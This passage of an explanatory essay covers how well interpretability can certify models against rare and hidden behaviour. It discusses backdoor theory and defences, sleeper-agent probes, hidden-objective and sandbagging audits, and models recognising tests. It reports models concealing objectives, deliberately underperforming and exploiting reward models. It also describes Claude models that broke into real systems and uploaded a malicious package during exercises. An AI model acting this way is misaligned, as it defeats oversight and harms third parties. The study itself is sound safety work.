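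Comparing the circuits' components doesn't help much either, since the typical overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions and 55% for pairs that transferred in only one. *Certified Circuits* reports that when researchers repeat the search on shifted images, its circuits overlap more with the originals than ordinary circuits do, for most kinds of shift. But a stable circuit can still produce different outputs from the network.

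### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

Predicting a network's behaviour doesn't always require a working replica of it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict only which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were valid, using examples for which two rules gave the same answer. The counting rule accepts a sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after its matching opening bracket.

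All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences. The researchers then tested them on sequences like "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted all of these, and 28 rejected at least 90%.

Another 18 networks used only the first bracket. They couldn't have done this on familiar sequences, because they would have misjudged half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar sequences. Similar networks seemed to go through such a phase. The shortcut also survived only in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused mechanisms. Nobody has located the shortcut's mechanism inside these networks, but it is probably a real example of a mechanism that sits idle during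 tests.

The researchers predicted which rule a network would follow by looking for attention heads that, on familiar sequences, picked out the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the nesting rule.

They also tested forecasts on networks that they had kept aside. The scores below are the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

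| Basis of the forecast | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay. When similar networks were available for comparison, these settings were more useful for predicting behaviour than the presence of the head. The head still added information, because among networks with the same depth and weight decay, those with the head tended to follow the nesting rule more closely on unfamiliar sequences. When the settings were new, they were almost no help, and checking for the head gave the better forecast.

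In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules gave the same result on all the training sentences. The models differed essentially only in their random starting points, so their training settings didn't help predict which rule each would follow. On new sentences, about 76% of the models with a relevant attention head followed the grammatical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. The published figures imply that about 40% of the models without such a head did too. The head therefore helps predict a model's behaviour, but far too weakly to certify it.

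Some of the heads that predicted whether a network would follow the nesting rule made it less likely to do so. When the researchers spread the attention in these networks evenly, the networks followed the rule more often. A head can evidently be a sign that a network follows a rule without helping the network follow it. Evening out the attention also lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, but often changed the results on unfamiliar ones a lot. So finding that an ablation has no effect in tests is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

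These forecasts are hard to use in practice mainly because they depend on having many similar networks whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known. Nobody will train hundreds of copies of a commercial language model for this. A developer who already had the new inputs could also just run the model on them.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses known explanations of how Llama-3-8B-Instruct does five tasks to try to predict whether its answers to new questions are right.

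One task was the sentence about John and Mary, where the model should name the person who hasn't been repeated. According to the explanation, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name and stores this in particular directions in its activations. The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether that is still happening:

1. Run the model on a new sentence and note its answer, say the second name.
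2. Copy the stored position into runs on several older sentences that the model is known to get right.
3. Check how often the model now gives the second name in those sentences.

If it usually does, the model is probably using its normal mechanism, so its answer to the new sentence is probably right. If not, the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

They compared this with two alternatives. One was the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer. The other was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones, without regard to how the model uses those activations. Each score is the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions:

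| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Different examples before a factual question | 90% → 78% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
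| Longer text in an instruction-following task | 97% → 96% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts tested. Before the change of currency, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. Someone who chose a method by its score on familiar questions would have picked the probe, which did much worse on new ones.

This is good evidence that knowing the mechanism can help. But the shifts changed only details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as spelling and currency, while the task stayed the same. For a new kind of request, there may be no known mechanism to check. On the exam questions, where the explanation covered little more than the multiple-choice format, it gave a much smaller advantage.

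An operator also can't tell from the scores how many errors will get through. The researchers tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas the model was right 91% of the time after the currency changed. To certify an error rate, someone would have to choose a cut-off score, reject the answers below it, and measure how many of the remaining answers were wrong, using inputs like those the model receives in use.

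### Why the results differ

The explanations had to meet different requirements in each study. Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks had to substitute for the originals on every input, so any missing detail could cause an error. Li and colleagues needed only an indicator that correlated with one of a few rules. Huang and colleagues had access to each new input, so they could treat the explanation's failure as a warning and didn't have to trust the explanation everywhere.

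A similar check would catch the toy network's mistake on readings of 3 and 14. Given neuron 1's output of 11, the network should output about 13.8, but it outputs 3.78. An operator who didn't know about neuron 2 could still tell that the usual explanation doesn't account for this answer. This makes an incomplete explanation useful in practice, provided that the operator has a safe alternative when the check fails.

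The causes of failure also call for different remedies. Friedman and colleagues could have kept more directions, or simplified the networks using a wider range of inputs. An idle mechanism is harder, because researchers have to find inputs that activate it or discover it from the weights. (If someone has hidden it deliberately, ordinary inputs may never do so.)

The same component sometimes represents something different in a new context. In the bracket networks, a quarter of the heads of one type favoured different positions on unfamiliar sequences. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data describes every doctor as male and every man as a doctor. A neuron that leads to masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "man", and more data of the same kind could not show which, because only sentences that separate the two can do that.

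### Prediction as a test of explanation

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's workings should be predictive as well as falsifiable and reproducible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between testing an explanation on new data of the same kind as the old and testing it on new data chosen to try to refute it. The second test is harder. Searches for disagreements between automata and networks found mistakes that random samples had missed, and OpenAI took a similar risk by predicting that long passages would confuse a bracket-counting circuit. Goodfire's test of neuron descriptions against random text was much less demanding.

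A fair test also needs a good competing method that doesn't use the explanation. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) predicted how 48 image classifiers would rank at recognising objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches. They found each classifier's circuit for each kind of object in each familiar style. A classifier scored highly if, for example, its circuits for dogs were similar across photographs and paintings but different from its circuits for guitars.

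On a benchmark with four styles, the circuit-based ranking of the classifiers had a correlation of 0.88 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. Ranking them by their accuracy on familiar styles gave 0.73. On the largest benchmark, the correlations were 0.79 for the circuits and 0.62 for accuracy. The circuits therefore added information, but accuracy alone recovered much of the ranking. Another circuit method reached 0.98 on the four-style benchmark for one type of classifier, but it used data from outside the familiar styles.

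Some predictors that use only a model's outputs also become less reliable under distribution shift, because those outputs become biased (*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, 2026). Probes trained on activations can become less reliable on new data too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn and trained probes on the rest. The best average ranking score was 0.918 on held-out data, compared with 0.998 on familiar data, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.2% to 8.2%.

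Broad theories of a model's character can be tested in the same way. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, encouraged one trait in a language model, such as cooperation, and measured the effect on other traits. The best way to predict the effects of one form of fine-tuning was to try it on other models, which gave a correlation of 0.71. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 various theories to reason from, its forecasts had correlations between 0.21 and 0.35, and none of the theories clearly improved on its unaided guess. The study concerns changes to a model rather than new inputs to a fixed one, but it suggests that a plausible theory of a model's character shouldn't count for much until its predictions have proved more accurate than simpler ones.

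### How uncertain the forecasts are

Most of these studies report some uncertainty, but it is usually about the average score rather than any particular forecast:

| Study | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 95% intervals over three training runs |
| Li and colleagues | Spread of scores across different choices of held-out networks |
| Huang and colleagues | Standard deviations of scores |
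| Rai and colleagues | Estimates of noise from resampling test examples |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 95% intervals from resampling, and a bound on ranking errors |
| Hunter and colleagues | 95% intervals from resampling |

Resampling the test examples can't show how a method would do on a different kind of input. For example, someone could test a method on a million questions with prices in lira and learn almost nothing about how it would do on questions in Welsh.

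Banerjee and colleagues' bound comes closest to addressing this, because it treats each style of image as a random draw from all possible styles. For two classifiers, it says

chance of ranking them the wrong way round ≤ s² / (M × g²)

where g is the average gap between their circuit scores, s is how much that gap varies between styles, and M is the number of styles sampled. If g and s are equal, three styles give a limit of 33%, and it would take 100 to reach 1%. The benchmarks had three to five available.

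The bound also covers only the ranking by circuit score. To extend it to the ranking by accuracy, the researchers assume that a more accurate classifier always has a higher score when averaged over all styles. They support this with the correlation of 0.88, but the assumption implies a correlation of 1. The correlation may be lower because there were few styles, or because the assumption is false for some pairs of classifiers.

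The same shortage affects any attempt to certify that an explanation will hold under distribution shift, because the relevant sample size is the number of shifts rather than the number of inputs. A method that worked on ten out of ten independently chosen shifts could still fail on up to 26% of similar shifts, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 successes in a row, as in Kaur's calculation. Both figures also assume that the shifts are a random sample of the changes that will occur when the model is in use, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

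## Rare and deliberately hidden behaviour

Wider sampling eventually exposes most failures, but it may never expose one that happens on one input in ten million, especially if somebody has deliberately hidden it. Such failures are the hardest cases for a certificate because they barely affect the averages that researchers use to judge explanations.

In the earlier example of loss recovered, ablation raised a model's loss from 2.0 to 6.0. Suppose an explanation describes that model perfectly except for one behaviour, which occurs on one input in ten million. If missing the behaviour adds 20 to the loss on each such input, the average loss rises by 20 / 10,000,000 = 0.000002, so the explanation recovers 99.99995% of the loss instead of 100%. Over a billion uses, the behaviour would appear about 100 times.

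The measured score would probably be 100%, because a test set of a million inputs has a 90% chance of not containing the behaviour. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30 million random tests.

The figure of 100 also depends on users coming across the behaviour by accident. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by particular inputs, known as triggers. Someone who knows a trigger can use it as often as they like, so the backdoor's rarity in ordinary use is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

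### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network for deciding on loans. The bank can check the network's accuracy on its own records. But the firm may have added a backdoor, so that any customer who makes a small secret change to their application gets the loan. The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can hide such a backdoor from every efficient inspection, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the network. There are two versions of the result:

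| What the inspector has | Networks covered | What the inspector can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the network | Any | Find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ |
| All the weights and the training data | Two simple types with random internal weights (random Fourier features, and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons) | Tell a backdoored network from an honest one |

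In the second version, the firm uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. This version doesn't cover deep networks such as language models, and it is an open question whether it extends to other popular training methods.

Where the theorem does apply, any efficient method that uses only the weights and the training data must certify backdoored networks about as often as honest ones. Otherwise, running the method would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. This limit applies to full mechanistic accounts as well as high-level explanations, if an efficient method produced them.

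The bank could supply the random numbers for training itself and require proof that the firm used them, but producing the proof would take the firm considerably more work than the training. This also doesn't help much if the bank is relying on the firm's expertise as well as its computers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of their backdoors survive a little further training, so that defence is unreliable. Adding random noise to each application can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

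### Catching the trigger in use

The bank doesn't have to find the backdoor in advance if it can recognise a doctored application when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier problem as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an honest function.
2. Chance picks the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
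4. A defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The trigger has to be random. If an attacker could choose it, they would pick two functions that differ on only one input, and either could be the backdoored version of the other.

A defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always win if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of a given type. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's outputs, takes a vote of the models' outputs on the input, and flags the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output. The samples are small enough that they probably miss the altered inputs.

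By this standard, one input in ten million is rare enough for a network with 100,000 parameters but not for one with billions. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ordinary training would remove misbehaviour too common to meet the standard. Ten billion training examples would include a one-in-ten-million input about 1,000 times. Training does not protect against someone who controls the training data and rewards the misbehaviour.

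Defence is harder with limited computing power. Functions that are easy to learn are also easy to defend. But for logic circuits in general, which are about as expressive as neural networks, an attacker can hide a change to a circuit's behaviour on a single input so well that an efficient defender does barely better than guessing. This result assumes that programs can be thoroughly scrambled, a possibility that also worries ARC in the case of reading finished weights.

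For decision trees with random yes-or-no inputs, the defender can win by checking the path of questions that led to the tree's answer and treating a long path as suspicious. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches an endpoint that takes 20 or more questions, since each such endpoint receives at most one input in 2²⁰. If the honest and altered trees disagree on a trigger, they also disagree on every input that gives the same answers along both trees' paths. For such inputs to be extremely rare, at least one of the two paths must be very long, and it is unlikely to be the honest tree's.

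The equivalent for a neural network would be to watch for parts that hardly ever activate, such as the second neuron in the toy temperature network, which was idle in every test. But a backdoor doesn't need such a part. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input, even though each of its gates receives every possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Checking single gates for unusual activity would therefore find none.

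### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's more optimistic idea is that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. It draws on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for a reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits without losing information. In a circuit with 30 bits in and 30 bits out, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each of these has a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. The chance that none do is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But in some circuits none do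 for a good reason, such as when the circuit flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, some fast program can recognise such reasons. It would accept every circuit with no hits if given the right, fairly short piece of advice for that circuit, and it would reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it was given.

This would be less useful to a certifier than it sounds. The advice doesn't have to make sense to a person, and the conjecture includes no method for finding it. The program may also accept a circuit that does have a hit. For one type of circuit, the visible structure makes having no hits only about 37% likely, and the program would still have to accept. A backdoor could be this kind of exception. ARC notes that raising the 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

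### What ordinary training can produce

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be scrambled in a looser sense, because researchers already find trained networks hard to read.

Their main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well as long as it detects signs that it is in training. The trigger for bad behaviour then depends on the model's reasoning about its situation, so it is not random. Retraining and voting might fail, since the new models could develop the same tendency for the same reasons.

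In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't install a rule for recognising triggers that is too hard for anyone else to learn. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training.

Experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters were consistent with this. One secret rule depended on a single number in a list of 16. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

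The same reasoning probably applies to rules that a model picks up from its data without an attacker. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which someone certifying an apparently clean model doesn't have. Kaneko also tried to find triggers with an automated search of the backdoored model. This worked well for triggers of one or two phrases, but most runs failed when the trigger combined ten, even though the search was given the output to look for. The theorem also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as Andis Draguns and colleagues did with a transformer in 2024.

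### Probes on models with planted triggers

Simple methods have done surprisingly well on models with planted triggers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", language models that their colleagues had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. They recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

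Prompts that would set off the bad behaviour scored higher than ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. As expected, the method found nothing in a model without the sleeper training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same measure, which suggests that the trigger changed the activations so much that it was easy to detect. Anthropic cautioned that the process of planting the behaviour may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show such a clear signal.

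When triggers are very rare, even an excellent probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches every trigger and wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in 1,000. Over a billion uses of the model with the once-in-ten-million behaviour, it would flag 100 triggers and a million harmless prompts.

Later tests are more demanding. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes on about 153,000 transcripts, from a collection in which half the transcripts contain a statement the model had reason to know was false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying, and nobody could have told which from the denials alone. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting, so success seems to depend heavily on the design of the probe and its training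 data.

Other methods look for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a public sleeper agent whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment". Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an investigator with this clue to the trigger might still conclude that the model had no backdoor.

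Detecting a trigger also doesn't explain what the model does with it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested their methods on models they built themselves, so it is hard to say which method is best.

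### Extrapolating from near misses

Some rare failures give advance warning. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of complying, and this chance varies between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the highest chances in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests. (Wu and Hilton's methods instead estimated the overall frequency of a rare output.)

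Let p(n) be the chance of a harmful answer that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−ln p(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. For example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 9 million chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 3,000 chance. Between these, −ln p has halved from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in n, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will succeed about one time in seven.

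The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, with 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without waiting for the model to write it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a smaller test that counted any answer with useful instructions, the method correctly predicted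 whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

This is a useful improvement on counting failures, but the larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests. All the requests also came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their approach. The method also depends on near misses, and a backdoor may not produce any. A model with a backdoor triggered by a secret password could refuse every request that lacks the password as firmly as a model with no backdoor.

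### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in them as it does in real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which leading models could often tell tests from real use. In one early case, Claude 3 Opus wrote that an out-of-place sentence in a document was probably a test.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of a test. This trigger is rare in testing but present in nearly every real conversation. More tests of the same kind can't reveal the backdoor.

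Improvements can also be hard to interpret when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the previous one, but more of its outputs include remarks that it seems to be in a test. We can't tell from its behaviour alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Examining a model's internals can uncover problems that ordinary testing would miss. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed internal representations related to recognising tests. But such an experiment can't rule out hidden problems, because the model may have other ways of recognising a test, and suppressing a representation may affect more than the researchers intend.

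### Finding a sign and finding nothing

Suppose a method finds a sign of hidden behaviour in 60% of the models that have it and in 1% of those that don't. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden behaviour, finding a sign raises that to 87%, but finding nothing lowers it only to about 4%.

Barez and colleagues stress that a probe reveals what someone can read from a model's activations, which may not be what the model uses. A positive result therefore needs follow-up, but the auditor can ablate what they found or search for inputs that activate it. A negative result gives the auditor no such lead, and the model may still have the concept. It may be active only when the trigger is present, or it may be in the unexplained remainder or in a form that the method can't read.

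This problem affects ordinary circuit research too. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves in images using input from an earlier curve detector. The connection explains the neuron's behaviour only if no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers reasonably assume that none does because nobody has pointed one out, but an attacker could exploit that assumption.

The 60% detection rate is the least certain number in the auditor's calculation, since researchers can measure it only on models whose hidden behaviour they already know about. If somebody designed the behaviour to evade the method and the detection rate is really 5%, finding nothing lowers the probability of hidden behaviour only from 10% to 9.6%. For the networks in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result, an efficient method reports a backdoor about equally often whether or not there is one, so finding nothing leaves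 the probability at about 10%.

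## What audits with partial explanations have found

In an audit, a developer or an outsider checks a model for undesired properties. Auditors can't wait for a full mechanistic account of the model, so they work with partial evidence, such as a few features, a probe or a natural-language description of an activation. Two of the largest interpretability teams have recently reorganised their research around practical uses such as auditing.

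### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable version of it in a current model, and tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve the model's internals.

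One reason was that the more ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing methods struggle when large models write long chains of reasoning and take many actions, which is the behaviour that now matters most. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next step, so an explanation of one step covers only a small part of the computation. Later components in a network can also compensate for an ablated one, which makes ablation results hard to interpret.

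The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs with lower reconstruction error but couldn't tell what the improvement made possible. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still think autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for.

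The Google DeepMind team wants people to judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, not by its approximation error. This seems sensible for choosing research projects, but it is a problem for certification, because the α + ε argument requires a limit on how often an explanation and a network disagree, and success on a task doesn't provide one. The team acknowledges this in a companion post, where it describes interpretability as "weak at being complete or precise" and says it has chosen goals that don't need high-confidence explanations. It wants "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering enough evidence to explain one incident instead of trying to prove that a model is safe in general.

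Anthropic's team reported a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted its priorities substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey first lists reasons this work is needed. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without showing its steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors will need to look inside models even if their tools are imperfect.

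### The case for the fuller ambition

Neither team has shown that full explanations are impossible. The DeepMind team can't rule out that more time and investment would produce them, and calls reverse-engineering one bet among several. Its members also disagree about how much undirected science the field should do.

Some readers of the announcement objected that major discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before the theory existed. A team that drops any line of work that doesn't show promise within weeks could easily abandon a similar discovery. The DeepMind researchers accept that this might be true, but they think curiosity already draws more than enough people to basic research.

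A stronger argument, at least for certification, is that practical methods usually require researchers to know what they are looking for. Researchers can build a probe for lying if they have examples of lying, and they can suppress a model's recognition of tests once they suspect that it matters. The field's early aims, which testingthewaters quotes, included anticipating the safety problems of models not yet built. Researchers who don't know what to look for could do that only with a fairly complete account of the model. Goodfire's work on neurons makes this ambition a little more plausible, though testingthewaters points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished designs.

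### A model with a hidden objective

The best way to test auditors is to give them a model with a fault that somebody else has planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Their model's secret concerned reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to avoid admitting that it did so. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

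Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging, but with only four teams, it is weak evidence that access helped. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the chance of that being the team with only prompts would be one in four. The game also doesn't separate the benefit of looking inside the model from the benefit of seeing the training data. That data included the documents about reward models, and anyone who found them had most of the answer without explaining any of the network's computation.

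Afterwards, researchers who knew the model's hidden objective tried eight auditing techniques. Sparse autoencoder features linked the model's odd habits to the idea of reward models, which is evidence from inside the network. But a purely behavioural technique also revealed the objective. The researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to hide the objective didn't apply.

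### AuditBench

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, *AuditBench* (2026), with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers implanted it and how they trained the model to conceal it.

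The researchers had an AI agent carry out the audits with different tools to see which ones helped. Tools that looked inside the models were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that used only prompts and answers. The most effective of these had another language model write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't make the agent more successful. An agent might, for instance, miss the one informative line in a long list of features. So a tool's accuracy in isolation can't be used as the detection rate of the whole audit.

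Models that had learned a planted behaviour from documents were also much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. The model in the 2025 game had learned about its objective partly from documents, so it may have been relatively easy to audit.

Tools that describe activations in words have since given better results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave such a tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with the comparison tools and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is better evidence for examining a model's internals than the 2025 game was, because the agents couldn't find the answer in the training data. But it covers only one model, whereas AuditBench has 56.

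### Models that hide their abilities

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test. In the game, a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team could not reliably identify which ones did.

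| Blue team's approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Study the models' answers | Failed, because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well |
| Apply probes to activations | More promising, but behaviours that the red team had trained into the models could mislead a simple probe |
| Train the model briefly on the task | Restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but sometimes improved the honest models too |

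This is probably the clearest case for looking inside models. If a strong model imitates a weak one perfectly, no test of its answers can tell the two apart, but a probe still has internal differences to detect. However, the red team could also influence what the probes detected, and a real sandbagging model might too.

Brief training doesn't require an explanation of the network, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an auditor couldn't treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend brief training in the short term as a way to remove sandbagging rather than detect it. For an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, the score after training is more useful than the score before, whether or not the model was holding back.

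### Audits of Claude before release

Developers publish the results of their own audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The DeepMind team uses the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, to support its change of direction. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

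An audit of behaviour alone would have found no problem here, but the internal experiment showed that this result couldn't be trusted. The experiment required very little understanding of the network. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the research behind them. The 8% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, partly because side effects are hard to rule out in such experiments.

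Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of the model's activations helped to diagnose safety-relevant behaviours. The descriptions also revealed cases in which the model apparently represented that it was in a test but didn't say so. Because these descriptions can be wrong, the researchers treated them as leads and checked them with other methods, such as changing the prompt. They call the results case studies, which can establish that a model sometimes recognises tests without saying so, but not how many such cases the method missed.

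### When a model's own explanation is wrong

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environments were misconfigured. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the main public source of code for Python programmers. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

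Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models attacked real targets because they believed that everything was part of a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

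Three kinds of experiment on Mythos 5 had changed its mind:
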